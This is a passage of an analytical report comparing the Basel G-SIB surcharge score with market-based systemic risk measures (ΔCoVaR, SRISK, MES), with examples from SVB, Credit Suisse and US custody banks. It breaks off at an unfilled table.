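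### Dollar ΔCoVaR and a surcharge based on it

Jiron, Passmore and Werman (2021), in *An empirical foundation for calibrating the G-SIB surcharge*, found a much clearer relationship using very similar data. They also had 73 listed banks from the Basel sample, for 2013 to 2018, and they also used a world share index and three years of daily prices. However, they multiplied ΔCoVaR by each bank's market value, and they removed the cap on the substitutability category from the G-SIB score. They then fitted this equation:

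*log(dollar ΔCoVaR) = constant + 0.004 × score + 0.015 if the bank is above the cut-off*

The coefficient of 0.004 is statistically significant. Because the equation is in logarithms, it means that a bank with 100 more points has a dollar ΔCoVaR about 49% higher (e^0.4 = 1.49).

The 0.015 is the estimated jump at the cut-off, which Jiron and colleagues set at 150 points instead of 130. This is a difference of only 1.5% and is not statistically significant. The official surcharge jumps from zero to 1% at the cut-off. The market data give no sign that banks just above the cut-off are much more dangerous than banks just below it, though supervisors have to set a cut-off somewhere.

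Jiron and colleagues then calculated the surcharges the equation would imply. They started from the principle behind the Basel surcharge, that a G-SIB's expected damage (the chance of failure times the damage from failure) should be no greater than that of a bank at the cut-off. They used dollar ΔCoVaR as a proxy for the damage and estimated the chance of failure from the yearly returns of 351 banks between 1990 and 2018, counting a bank as failing if it lost more than 2.5% of its risk-weighted assets in a year. On their estimates, a bank with no surcharge has a 2.15% chance of failing each year, and a 1% surcharge lowers that to 1.45%.

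JPMorgan had an uncapped score of 565 at the end of 2018. With unrounded coefficients, the equation gives a dollar ΔCoVaR a little over six times that of a bank at the cut-off. JPMorgan's chance of failure must therefore be about one-sixth as high, or roughly 0.33% a year, which requires a surcharge of 5.81%, compared with the official 2.5%.

| Bank | Uncapped score, end of 2018 | Official surcharge | CoVaR-based surcharge |
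|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 565 | 2.5% | 5.81% |
| Citigroup | 426 | 2.0% | 3.53% |
| HSBC | 425 | 2.0% | 3.51% |
| Bank of America | 323 | 1.5% | 2.07% |
| Barclays | 276 | 1.5% | 1.47% |
| Goldman Sachs | 236 | 1.5% | 0.98% |
| BNY Mellon | 205 | 1.0% | 0.62% |
| State Street | 157 | 1.0% | 0.09% |

The average surcharge would fall by 0.13 percentage points. Most G-SIBs would need less capital, but a few at the top would need much more. Jiron and colleagues conclude that investors see the very largest G-SIBs as a greater concern than the rest.

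The 5.81% surcharge is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because nearly two-thirds of JPMorgan's increase comes from removing the substitutability cap. With its official score of 437, the same curve would give a surcharge of about 3.7%. The result also depends on Jiron and colleagues' assumption that damage grows exponentially with the score, which has the most effect at the very top, where JPMorgan is the only bank.

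Share prices determine how steep the surcharge curve is, but two banks with the same score get the same surcharge even if one has a far higher ΔCoVaR. So the table can't show whether investors' view of any particular bank's risk matches its score.

### The large US banks

The agreement is closest among the biggest US banks. The Office of Financial Research ranked 27 US bank holding companies by assets, G-SIB score and several market-based measures. The table below orders the eight US G-SIBs by these rankings. The last column gives their order by plain ΔCoVaR at the end of 2017, from Busch and colleagues.

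| Bank | Score | Assets | CoVaR | Distress insurance premium | SRISK | Plain ΔCoVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Citigroup | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bank of America | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Wells Fargo | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Morgan Stanley | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| BNY Mellon | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
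| State Street | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| **Rank correlation with score** | | **0.88** | **0.95** | **0.95** | **0.74** | **0.05** |

The G-SIB score has a rank correlation of 0.95 with CoVaR, while total assets alone have a rank correlation of 0.98. A regulator could therefore have predicted the CoVaR ranking from total assets at least as well as from all the Basel indicators. The gap is too small to show that assets are the better predictor, because it reflects only one more pair of neighbouring banks changing places.

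Wells Fargo is the exception on SRISK, which was zero even though the bank was the third-largest in the US by assets and had the fifth-highest score. US Bancorp and PNC also had an SRISK of zero, and the OFR attributes the zeros in its data to the relatively low volatility of these banks' shares. The score doesn't include volatility, so this disagreement is to be expected given how the two measures are defined.

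Each of the three market-based measures ranks seven of the eight G-SIBs among its top eight US banks. CoVaR and the distress insurance premium leave out State Street, and SRISK leaves out Wells Fargo. Ranking banks by total assets also puts seven of the eight in the top eight, leaving out State Street.

The agreement is weaker among smaller banks. Across all 26 banks that have a score in the OFR's ranking, the rank correlation with CoVaR is 0.77 for the score and 0.87 for assets. Among the 18 that are not G-SIBs, the correlations drop to 0.38 and 0.65. Northern Trust, a custody specialist, ranks 9th by score and 21st by CoVaR, while Citizens Financial, an ordinary commercial bank, ranks 24th by score and 12th by CoVaR. Much of the agreement in the full group comes from easy comparisons, since all the measures rank JPMorgan above a regional lender.

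### Market value or choice of sample?

One study finds a correlation of 0.95 and another finds 0.24, which could be because they used different banks or different measures. Comparing only the eight US G-SIBs keeps the banks the same. Their order by score did not change between the two dates, but the rank correlation is 0.95 with the OFR's CoVaR and only 0.05 with plain ΔCoVaR.

The OFR does not specify whether its CoVaR is in dollars. It probably is, or at least includes size, because the ranking follows assets so closely and the OFR describes size as the most important factor in it. State Street shows the effect of size most clearly. It ranked first on plain ΔCoVaR because its shares moved closely with the market in bad times, but it ranks last when size is included because it is much smaller than JPMorgan or Citigroup.

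With only eight banks, one bank can change the result a lot. Leaving out State Street raises the rank correlation with plain ΔCoVaR from 0.05 to 0.57 but barely changes the correlation with the OFR's CoVaR, which becomes 0.93. The two sources also differ in date and may define the system differently, so the contrast between them is only suggestive.

*Comparing Different Systemic Risk Measures for European Banking System* (Di Clemente, 2018) provides a cleaner test. It ranks 25 banks by marginal expected shortfall (MES) and by component expected shortfall, which is MES multiplied by the bank's share of the sector's market value. Both rankings use the same banks, dates and share prices, so market value is the only difference.

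Ten of the 25 banks were on the FSB's 2015 list, so a random choice of ten would contain four G-SIBs on average. The ten banks with the highest MES include six. Multiplying by market value raises that to nine. HSBC, which had the highest surcharge of any European bank, moves from 24th place to first, and National Bank of Greece falls from first to 15th. ΔCoVaR comes in between, with seven G-SIBs among its top ten. (Di Clemente counts eight, but Lloyds, Intesa Sanpaolo and Commerzbank were all missing from the FSB's list.)

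The two global studies use almost identical samples, so sample choice can't explain much of the difference between their results. In a regression by Busch and colleagues, a size score 100 points higher is associated with a ΔCoVaR score about 7 points higher, a rise of about 5% on a base of just over 140. In Jiron and colleagues' equation, a G-SIB score 100 points higher is associated with a dollar ΔCoVaR 49% higher. One slope is for size and the other for the overall score, but the gap is so wide that it probably comes mostly from market value, which tends to be higher at banks with higher scores.

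The choice of sample still has some effect. Dropping three Chinese banks raised the global correlation from 0.24 to 0.30, and adding smaller US banks to the eight G-SIBs lowered the rank correlation from 0.95 to 0.77. Studies that cover only one country or region also avoid the problem of matching Asian share prices to a world index. But multiplying by market value makes a bigger difference in these comparisons, and the agreement it produces shows little more than that high-scoring banks are large.

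### Evidence from credit default swaps

The same banks can also rank very differently on the same measure across studies. Moratis and Sakellaris (2021), in *Measuring the Systemic Importance of Banks*, calculated ΔCoVaR for 49 large banks worldwide. BNP Paribas, Société Générale, Crédit Agricole and Deutsche Bank all ranked in the bottom quarter. In Di Clemente's European ranking, those four banks had the highest ΔCoVaR. The studies cover different periods and compare the banks with different peers, but a regulator would still struggle to decide which ranking to use.

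The distress insurance premium has a similar weakness. *Systemic risk measurement*, an article that sorts banks into surcharge buckets by this premium and by SRISK, found that the premium's rankings change considerably with the size of loss that counts as a systemic crisis. It tried thresholds of 5%, 15% and 25% of the banking system's liabilities.

Moratis and Sakellaris built a measure from credit default swaps. They estimated how much a sudden rise in the price of insuring one bank's debt spreads to every other bank, after allowing for market-wide movements. They then ranked banks by the sum of the shocks each one sends and receives. This ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with the SRISK ranking and zero with the ΔCoVaR ranking.

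It is also fairly stable. Rankings a year apart, which share no data, have an average correlation of 0.75. So market prices can produce steadier rankings than the ΔCoVaR scores in the ECB study.

For 45 of the banks, Moratis and Sakellaris also tested which characteristics go with a high total. After they controlled for total assets, profitability, capital and conditions in the bank's home country, G-SIBs sent shocks 0.19 standard deviations larger than other banks and received shocks 0.23 standard deviations larger. A one-standard-deviation increase in size added only about 0.05 standard deviations.

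This is some of the better evidence that designation reflects something besides size, because the measure is based on prices and isn't multiplied by the bank's size. However, the effect is modest, and the test used only whether a bank was a G-SIB, not its score. Designation could also cause part of the effect, because news about G-SIB rules affects every listed bank at once. That news could make the cost of insuring these banks move together even if their failures would do no more damage than other banks' failures.

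## Are market-based measures a sound yardstick for the score?

The weak correlation between the G-SIB score and plain ΔCoVaR could mean that the score ranks banks badly, or that ΔCoVaR does. Researchers can't tell which, because they can't observe how much damage each bank's failure would do. Benoit and colleagues give this as a reason for not trying to determine which market-based measure is best. They didn't want to use the official G-SIB list as the benchmark either, because that would mean assuming the list is right.

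The market-based measures can therefore only be checked indirectly. If they contradict one another, give wrong results in simple models, or fail to signal real crises in advance, then their disagreement with the score is weak evidence against it.

### Different measures pick different institutions

Benoit and colleagues calculated marginal expected shortfall (MES), SRISK and ΔCoVaR for 94 US financial firms, each worth more than $5 billion in mid-2007. For every trading day from 2000 to 2010, they listed the ten firms that ranked highest on each measure. On 46% of those days, no firm was on all three lists.

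| Pair of measures | Average overlap between top-ten lists |
|---|---|
| MES and ΔCoVaR | 43% |
| MES and SRISK | 19% |
| SRISK and ΔCoVaR | 10% |

Two random lists of ten firms from a pool of 94 would overlap by about 11% on average, so SRISK and ΔCoVaR agree no better than chance about which firms belong in the top ten. On the last day of 2010, the SRISK list included Bank of America, Citigroup and JPMorgan, while the ΔCoVaR list included the tax preparer H&R Block and the fund manager Janus Capital.

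The sample contains many firms that are not banks, so the disagreement among large banks may be smaller. But if two measures are uncorrelated, no score can agree closely with both. A score that has a correlation of 0.9 with one can have a correlation of at most 0.44 with the other, because the squares of the two correlations can't add up to more than 1. A G-SIB score redesigned to match ΔCoVaR would then do poorly when tested against SRISK.

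Benoit and colleagues argue that the measures disagree because they are defined differently, not because they are unstable. They base this on the finding that each measure's ranking hardly changes from one day to the next. That is a weak test, since estimates a day apart use nearly the same data, and ΔCoVaR scores a year apart are much less alike.

### Beta and debt under other names

Two of the three rankings are close to rankings by much simpler quantities. Theory links MES to beta, and in the data beta accounts for 95% of the variation in MES between firms. The ten firms with the highest MES and the ten with the highest beta overlap by 85% on average. Benoit and colleagues see this as a serious problem, because if beta is a good measure of systemic risk, regulators could use beta itself, and bank capital rules have already covered market risk since 1996.

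A firm's liabilities account for 83% of the variation in SRISK, and beta for only 11%. Until early 2007, the SRISK top ten was the same as the top ten by leverage (total liabilities relative to market value). After the 2008 crisis, it was nearly the same as the top ten by liabilities. Agreement between the G-SIB score and SRISK may therefore show little more than that high-scoring banks have large liabilities, which are already on their balance sheets.

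By contrast, none of the five simple quantities that Benoit and colleagues tried explains more than 32% of the variation in ΔCoVaR between firms, on average. Their conclusion that one factor explains most of the variation in all three measures is true of ΔCoVaR only for changes over time. They estimated one fixed sensitivity for each firm, so a firm's ΔCoVaR could change only when its own value at risk did. Busch and colleagues re-estimated the sensitivity over time, so this criticism doesn't apply to their figures.

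ΔCoVaR therefore contains something that beta and liabilities do not. It could be information about spillovers, or it could be noise.

### When the system gets riskier and the measure falls

In *Pitfalls in the use of systemic risk measures*, Löffler and Raupach (2015) asked whether the measures would be sensible if researchers could estimate them perfectly. They modeled 50 banks, where each bank's return depends on a factor common to all banks and a shock of its own, and the system's return is the weighted average across banks. If a bank does something that makes the system more volatile, its measured contribution should rise.

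With normally distributed returns, the 99% version of ΔCoVaR reduces to

*ΔCoVaR = 2.33 × system's volatility × correlation between the bank and the system*

Suppose a bank makes a large bet unrelated to other banks' business. The system becomes slightly more volatile, because the bank is part of it. But the bank's shares become less correlated with other banks' shares, usually by enough to lower its ΔCoVaR. In one example, a bank that is half as exposed to the common factor as its peers raises the volatility of its own shocks from 15% to 25% a year, and its ΔCoVaR drops by 30%.

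This isn't rare. When all banks are equally exposed to the common factor, a bank that makes up less than 10% of the system can lower its ΔCoVaR by adding bank-specific risk, until that risk reaches 2.8 times its exposure to the factor. If regulators based a capital charge on ΔCoVaR, they would reward such a bank for taking more risk.

Busch and colleagues don't think this disqualifies ΔCoVaR as a guide to G-SIBs. They argue that the Basel Committee wants to know how much damage a bank's failure would do, whereas volatility relates to how likely failure is. They also think it unlikely that banks would manage their share-price volatility to reduce a capital charge, and point out that banks taking more risk would face higher capital requirements elsewhere. Finally, they doubt that the result applies to major global banks.

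Their first argument is good, and the size of the effect supports it. In the example, the bank's extra risk raises the system's volatility by only about 0.004 percentage points, from a base of 20%. ΔCoVaR moves in the wrong direction, but it misses very little harm. The doubt about global banks is less convincing. In Löffler and Raupach's model, the effect becomes more likely as a bank's share of the system shrinks, and even JPMorgan is a small part of a world share index.

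Other cases involve very large banks. If one bank makes up 45% of the system and has volatile shocks of its own, increasing its exposure to the common factor can raise its competitors' ΔCoVaR proportionally more than its own. MES has the same flaw. Beta can fall as a risky bank grows. In an extreme example, a bank with three times the usual exposure expands from almost nothing to 29% of the system. Its beta falls by one point, while the system's volatility rises from 20% to 32%.

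Löffler and Raupach's results on contagion are a bigger problem for a comparison with the G-SIB score, and the reply from Busch and colleagues doesn't cover them. In this version of the model, one of the 50 banks is infectious. Whenever its own shock is among the worst 5%, it passes a fraction of the loss to each of the other 49. As the fraction rises, the infectious bank becomes more dangerous, but its ΔCoVaR doesn't change until the fraction reaches about three-quarters. The banks it infects have a higher ΔCoVaR than it does.

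The infectious bank can have a terrible day because it suffers a shock of its own, which it passes on in part, or because the common factor collapses, which hits every bank in full. ΔCoVaR depends on the worst outcomes for the system on those days. Unless contagion is nearly complete, those outcomes come from the common factor, so the spillovers don't affect the infectious bank's ΔCoVaR. But an infected bank's bad days get worse as contagion increases, and on many of them the same loss has spread to the rest of the system.

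Löffler and Raupach note that a regulator might reasonably prefer to strengthen the banks that losses are likely to spread to, and a higher ΔCoVaR for those banks would then be useful. But the G-SIB score is meant to measure the harm a bank does to others, so in this model it should rank the infectious bank first. If real contagion works like this, a perfect score would disagree with ΔCoVaR. The model has only one infectious bank and a simple rule for spreading losses, so it shows that the reversal is possible but not how common it is.

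### How much proof share prices can provide

*Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2015) assumes that the measures are correct in principle and examines only sampling error, the opposite of Löffler and Raupach's approach.

They began by working out how reliable a measure has to be before a regulator should use it to single out banks. The alternative is to make every bank hold more capital, which prevents crises but imposes a cost on safe banks too. Singling out the risky banks is cheaper, but any that the measure misses can still cause a crisis. Danielsson and colleagues define reliability as the share of truly risky banks that the measure can identify beyond a reasonable doubt. Targeting is the better policy if reliability is at least

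*(crisis cost − capital cost) ÷ (crisis cost − share of risky banks × capital cost)*

Both costs come from a 2010 Basel Committee report. The expected cost of crises is 2.64% of output a year, and the cost of high capital at every bank is 0.72%. If 10% of banks are risky, the required reliability is 1.92 ÷ 2.568, or about 75%.

They then estimated the actual reliability of two measures, using daily returns for the 200 largest US financial firms from 1974 to 2012 and five years of data at a time. Average reliability was 39% for MES and 6% for CoVaR. If 20 of the 200 firms are truly risky, a regulator could prove that about eight of them are risky using MES, but only about one using CoVaR.

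The 75% requirement depends heavily on what crises cost. If they do no lasting damage to the economy, their expected cost is only 0.8% of output a year and the requirement drops to about 11%. MES would meet the lower requirement, but CoVaR would still fail. Danielsson and colleagues consider it rash to assume that crises leave no lasting damage.

Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is also a demanding standard. A measure that can't prove a particular bank is systemically risky may still be right on average, and a correlation across 73 banks doesn't require certainty about any of them. But the result is a good reason to ignore most disagreements about particular banks. For example, ΔCoVaR ranks Nordea first in the world and JPMorgan 21st, but sampling error could account for much of the gap.

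### Did the measures predict real distress?

The main argument for market-based measures is their record in crises. Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues tested theirs on the crisis of 2007-09. They combined MES with leverage to estimate each firm's tendency to run short of capital when the whole system is short. This estimate helped predict which firms would do badly in regulators' stress tests, whose shares would fall the most and whose credit default swaps would become more expensive. However, they published the measure in 2010, when they already knew the outcome of the crisis.

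Older crises provide a fairer test, because nobody designed the measures with them in mind. Brownlees, Chabot, Ghysels and Kurz studied the US banking panics between 1866 and 1933 and found, as Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret report, that CoVaR and SRISK were better at showing which institutions would suffer than at signalling a coming panic.

Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret ran the largest test themselves. They identified 21 periods of financial stress in the US, from a stock market crash in 1902-03 to the banking troubles of 2023, and calculated each firm's measures for the quarter before each period began. Their longest sample covers 4,054 institutions. Within a given period, firms with higher measures generally had more volatile shares and lower returns afterwards.

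The relationships are statistically significant but mostly small. Among firms in the same episode, the best market-based model tested accounted for 4.3% of the variation in volatility and 1% of the variation in returns. ΔCoVaR was much more informative in the two worst banking crises, the Great Depression and 2007-08, than in milder episodes, when it had no significant relationship with volatility.

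The measures did much better at predicting bank failures. Of 1,131 listed banking groups between 1959 and 2023, 51 failed or needed help from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits. The study reports AUC, the probability that a bank about to fail has a higher reading than one that isn't, for which random guessing would score 0.5. For failures within the next year, SRISK divided by market value scored 0.91, compared with 0.88 for leverage alone and 0.85 for a model based only on accounting figures such as profits and asset growth. Over three and five years, the accounting model did better than the market-based measures, scoring 0.81 and 0.77.

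Share prices contain information about which banks are in trouble, especially shortly before they fail. But nearly all of these tests look only at what happened to the bank itself. If a measure predicts a bank's failure, that counts as a success even if the failure hurts no one else. The G-SIB score is supposed to leave out the probability of failure, so it could do badly on all of these tests and still be a good score.

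Of the study's tests, the lending test comes closest to measuring harm to others, because a cut in lending hurts borrowers as well as the bank. Banks with a ΔCoVaR one percentage point higher had average loan growth 1.14 percentage points lower per quarter during stress episodes, and ΔCoVaR predicted this better than the other market-based measures did. But the test covers only each bank's own loans, so it can't show whether trouble at one bank made other banks lend less.

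### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, a G-SIB, and Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which was far from being one, collapsed within days of each other in March 2023. SVB had $208 billion in assets and was the 16th-largest bank in the US, according to Rosengren and Comati (2026). After depositors ran on SVB, US authorities announced on 12 March that they would use a legal provision called the systemic risk exception to protect all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit. They did the same for Signature Bank. Quartz reported that the US government had not treated SVB or Signature as systemically important until that weekend. A week later, UBS agreed to take over Credit Suisse in a deal arranged by the Swiss authorities.

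SVB's G-SIB score must have been very low. It had about €195 billion in assets. If the Basel sample had total exposures of around €100 trillion at the time, SVB's size score was about 20. To reach the cut-off of 130, it would have needed an average of nearly 160 in the other four categories. Even PNC, a larger bank, scored only 34 at the end of 2015. Supervisors had the data, since SVB's parent company disclosed its systemic-risk indicators. *The Fall of Silicon Valley Bank*, by Donohue, Feierstein and Crane, compares them with those of other large US banks.

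A dollar-based market measure would have ranked SVB low as well. SRISK can't exceed 8% of a bank's debts, so SVB's was below $17 billion no matter how pessimistic investors were. A bank with $3 trillion of debts can have an SRISK of up to $240 billion. Investors may also have been too optimistic about SVB. According to Money and Banking's *The Extraordinary Failures Exposed by Silicon Valley Bank's Collapse*, the bank was severely undercapitalized for most of a year before it failed, and investors either didn't notice or didn't care.

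Credit Suisse shows how erratic ΔCoVaR can be for a single bank. At the end of 2017 it had the 15th-highest G-SIB score, but in Busch and colleagues' data it ranked 50th out of 65 banks by ΔCoVaR. In their 2018 chart, which uses share prices up to November, it ranked third. A supervisor who relied on ΔCoVaR would have seen the bank go from unimportant to one of the most dangerous in less than a year, even though the two estimates share about two years of data. Both estimates predate the bank's collapse by more than four years.

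Credit Suisse and SVB are not a simple success and failure for the score. SVB does show that authorities may treat a bank's collapse as harmful even when its score is low. But the score is about damage to the world financial system, while the US authorities were worried about their own, and a bank can be important in one country without being important globally.

Other banks shared SVB's weakness. First Republic and Signature, both among the 30 largest US banks, also suffered runs and closed. If SVB had been the only bank with large losses and nervous depositors, its failure might have done much less damage. The G-SIB score treats each bank separately, so it can't capture shared weaknesses, whereas ΔCoVaR is meant to.

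Two cases also can't show how often the score is wrong. To measure that, researchers would need to count low-scoring banks that failed and did little harm, which rarely make the news, and high-scoring banks whose failure would have done little harm if the authorities had allowed it.

### Why rescues hide the outcome

The systemic risk exception is evidence that well-informed officials thought SVB's failure could be dangerous, but it doesn't measure the damage. Officials had good reason to be cautious, because the cost of an unnecessary rescue is limited and hard to see, while everyone would notice if they let a bank fail and a crisis followed.

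A proper test would compare the score with the harm each bank's failure causes when nobody intervenes. Rescues remove the most important cases from the data, because authorities are most likely to intervene where they expect the most harm. The invented example below shows this effect.

| Bank | G-SIB score | Damage without a rescue | Rescued? | Damage that researchers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $10 billion | No | $10 billion |
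| B | 150 | $60 billion | Yes | $5 billion |
| C | 400 | $300 billion | Yes | $5 billion |

The score correctly ranks the three banks by the damage they would do if they failed, but a researcher who looked only at the damage that occurred would conclude that the lowest-scoring bank was the most harmful. The G-SIB surcharge leaves even less data, because it is meant to stop high-scoring banks from failing.

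A rescue doesn't prevent all the damage from a bank failure. Rosengren and Comati note that after SVB failed, regional bank shares fell sharply and credit became harder to get, even though the authorities had protected depositors and the Federal Reserve had opened a new lending facility. The harm would presumably have been greater without these measures, but nobody can say by how much. Some of it would have happened even if SVB had survived, because other banks had similar problems.

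Expected rescues can affect market-based measures before anything goes wrong. If investors believe a government will save a large bank, they have less reason to sell other banks' shares when that bank gets into trouble, so its ΔCoVaR will understate the harm an unassisted failure would do. Acharya and colleagues consider share prices less prone to this bias than other prices, but they leave open whether growing government support has made the measures less accurate.

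Lehman Brothers is the best-known large firm that a government allowed to fail. All three measures that Benoit and colleagues studied rose for Lehman from around 2006, and SRISK rose the most. But Lehman failed in 2008, three years before the first G-SIB list and during a housing collapse that was already hurting other banks. Busch and colleagues point out that even after a default, it is hard to separate the damage a bank caused from everything else that was going wrong.

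## Do the other four categories add anything to bank size?

Total assets alone matched the CoVaR ranking of US banks at least as well as the G-SIB score did, and the score agreed best with market-based measures that multiply by market value, another measure of size. If the other four categories add almost no information beyond size, supervisors could drop them and spare banks the reporting.

In *Sizing Up Systemic Risk*, a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Haubrich and DeKoning (2017) concluded that size "dominates" in deciding which banks are systemically important, though they advised against ignoring the other categories. Size does dominate in the sense that it predicts a bank's score well, especially among US banks. But it does not have the largest weight in the formula, and ranking banks by size would not designate the same ones, because BNY Mellon and State Street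 are G-SIBs and several larger US banks are not.

### Size has a fifth of the weight

Size counts for 20% of the score, the same as each of the other four categories. Total exposures has the largest weight of any indicator, but only because the size category has no other indicators.

Across the whole sample, size also supplies about a fifth of the points, because the banks' shares add up to 10,000 in every category before the cap on substitutability is applied. The proportion varies a lot between individual banks. *Systemic Importance Data Shed Light on Global Banking Risks* (Loudis and Allahrakha, 2016) lists every indicator score for the 30 G-SIBs at the end of 2014. Size supplied 41% of China Construction Bank's points, 17% of JPMorgan's and 4% of State Street's, and 19% for the 30 banks together.

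Size can't account for about 80 percent of the points in the score. Haubrich and DeKoning write that it accounts for "about 80 percent of the systemic risk score", but their figure comes from a statistical technique that measures something other than its share of the points.

### How well size predicts the score

Haubrich and DeKoning fitted a straight line to the exposures and G-SIB scores of large US banks. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. It predicts a score of 147 for a bank with $1 trillion of exposures and 294 for one with $2 trillion.

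The second prediction is exactly double the first, and the published results include no constant term, so the line seems to pass through zero. That could change what the 91% means. The usual R², the share of variation that a line accounts for, compares the line's errors with the errors from guessing the average score for every bank. For a line through zero, statistical software usually compares them with the errors from guessing zero for every bank. Zero is a much worse guess, so the R² is higher. Suppose banks' sizes and scores both average 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and are unrelated. The usual R² would be zero, but the R² for a line through zero would be 98%.

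The difference is small here. The Office of Financial Research (OFR) lists the size and score of 34 US banks at the end of 2015. An ordinary line through those figures has an R² of 90% and an intercept of about -1 point, so it nearly passes through zero. Forcing it through zero raises the R² to 93%. If Haubrich and DeKoning's 91% comes from a line forced through zero, the ordinary R² would be about 87%.

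Their published statistics also imply about 107 observations, although only 33 or 34 US banks filed the data each year, so they probably combined about three years of data. Combining years doesn't inflate the R², but the same banks appear several times, so the estimate is less precise than it looks.

Size predicts the score less well outside the US. In the ECB study by Busch and colleagues, the correlation between size and the score is 0.81, so size accounts for 66% of the variation in scores. Without the three Chinese banks that they treated as outliers, the correlation is 0.87 and the share is 76%. Among the 30 G-SIBs in Loudis and Allahrakha's data, the correlation is only 0.60 and the share is 36%.

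Chinese banks are a large part of the reason. At the end of 2014, ICBC was the largest bank in the world by total exposures but ranked 12th by score. It had little business abroad and almost no privately negotiated derivatives. Agricultural Bank of China was ten times the size of State Street but scored 164 to State Street's 147. Leaving out the four Chinese G-SIBs raises the correlation from 0.60 to 0.82.

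### What the principal component shows

The 80% figure comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of several measures that accounts for the most variation among them. The analysis first rescales the measures to have the same average and spread. The best combination of five measures would then account for all of their total variation if they were identical, but only 20%, the share of any one measure, if they were unrelated.

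Haubrich and DeKoning found that the first component accounts for over 80% of the variation and has a correlation of 0.96 with total exposures. They describe the hidden factor as "mainly related to size".

Strictly, though, the 80% is the component's share of the variation among the measures. It isn't size's share of anything, and it isn't a share of the score. It mostly shows that the measures rise and fall together from bank to bank. If all five categories have the same correlation *r* with one another, the first component's share is

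*share = (1 + 4r) ÷ 5*

so a share of 80% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.75. Nothing in that number singles out size.

The correlation of 0.96 links the component to size, but other categories may be just as closely correlated with it. Busch and colleagues publish the correlations among all five categories for large banks worldwide, which are enough to calculate the component. Without the three Chinese banks, the component accounts for 75% of the variation. Its correlation is 0.90 with both size and complexity, and 0.96 with interconnectedness. By the Cleveland economists' reasoning, the hidden factor in the global data should be called interconnectedness.

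"Scale" might be a better name than "size". A bank that does more business generally has more loans, more derivatives, more foreign customers and more dealings with other banks. Total exposures measure scale well, but so do some of the other categories.

### Why any category would predict the score

The correlations from Busch and colleagues, without the three Chinese banks, are:

| Category | Correlation with size | Average correlation with the other four | Correlation with G-SIB score |
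|---|---|---|---|
| Size | – | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Interconnectedness | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Complexity | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Substitutability | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

The correlations between pairs of categories range from 0.46, for substitutability and cross-jurisdictional activity, to 0.89, for size and interconnectedness. The average across the ten pairs is 0.69.

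The five categories overlap so much that each will have a high correlation with their average, even if all five play exactly the same role. The correlation of 0.87 between size and the score is therefore not strong evidence that size drives the score.

To see how high, put the five categories on the same scale, so that each has a variance of 1, and suppose every pair has a correlation of *r*. The variance of their total is the sum of the five variances plus the covariances between them. There are 20 of those, counting each pair twice, so the variance is 5 + 20*r*. One category's covariance with the total is 1 (with itself) plus 4*r* (with the other four). Dividing this by the two standard deviations gives

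*correlation with the total = (1 + 4r) ÷ √(5 + 20r) = √((1 + 4r) ÷ 5)*

Using the total instead of the average makes no difference, because dividing by five doesn't change a correlation.

| Average correlation between categories | Each category's correlation with the score | Share of score variation it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 60% |
| 0.69 | 0.87 | 75% |
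| 0.90 | 0.96 | 92% |

At 0.69, the formula gives 0.87, the same as the figure for size. Size therefore predicts the score about as well as a typical category should, while interconnectedness and complexity predict it better. The formula is an approximation, because the real categories don't all have the same spread or correlations, but it comes within 0.1 of the true figure for every category.

The pattern is stronger in the US data. Among the OFR's 34 banks, size alone accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, and interconnectedness alone accounts for 98%. The eight banks with the highest interconnectedness scores are the eight US G-SIBs. A ranking by size leaves out two of them, BNY Mellon and State Street, which score high on interconnectedness because custody banks hold large deposits from other financial institutions.

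Size is itself part of the score, which slightly raises its correlation with the score. But size still accounts for 87% of the variation in the average of the other four categories across the 34 US banks. Large US banks do have more of nearly everything the formula counts.

There is therefore a reasonable argument for using size alone. If the categories mostly measure the same thing, one of them may be enough, and size is the easiest to report and explain. Interconnectedness might track systemic risk slightly better, but a supervisor could reasonably prefer the simpler measure. Whether the other categories are worth keeping then depends on the banks whose size is a poor guide to their systemic risk.

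### Banks that size would miss

The OFR's case against relying on size starts with BNY Mellon and State Street, which ranked 10th and 13th among the 34 US banks by total exposures at the end of 2015. Both qualify as G-SIBs because of their custody business. State Street had 15% of the sample's assets in custody but only 0.3% of the sample's total exposures. Substitutability supplied 100 of State Street's 148 points, even after the cap, and the bank averaged about 60 in the other four categories. Both banks were still on the 2025 G-SIB list (ABA Banking Journal, 2025), and the 2026 list has the same members.

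A size cut-off low enough to include State Street would also include U.S. Bancorp, HSBC North America, PNC, Capital One and TD Group's US business. Those five all scored 44 or less.

The same thing happens further down the ranking. Northern Trust had a lower size score than Capital One (17 compared with 47) but a higher G-SIB score (56 compared with 20). Northern Trust scored 201 for substitutability, while Capital One scored 2. HSBC North America and TD Group's US business had fairly similar total assets, but HSBC's scores for derivatives and underwriting helped bring its G-SIB score to 44, while TD's was 18.

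*Systemic Importance Indicators for 33 U.S. Bank Holding Companies* (Allahrakha, Glasserman and Young, 2015) found that six US banks had higher substitutability scores than their size would suggest. Three were the custody specialists. Two others, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, had large underwriting businesses. The sixth, Deutsche Bank's US trust subsidiary, was the smallest bank in the data but handled a large volume of payments.

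Their figures can also be used to test the Cleveland line on individual banks. The table below compares each bank's score with the line's prediction, which is the bank's exposures at the end of 2013 multiplied by 147 points per $1 trillion.

| Bank | Exposures, $ billion | Predicted score | Actual score | Predicted bucket | Actual bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
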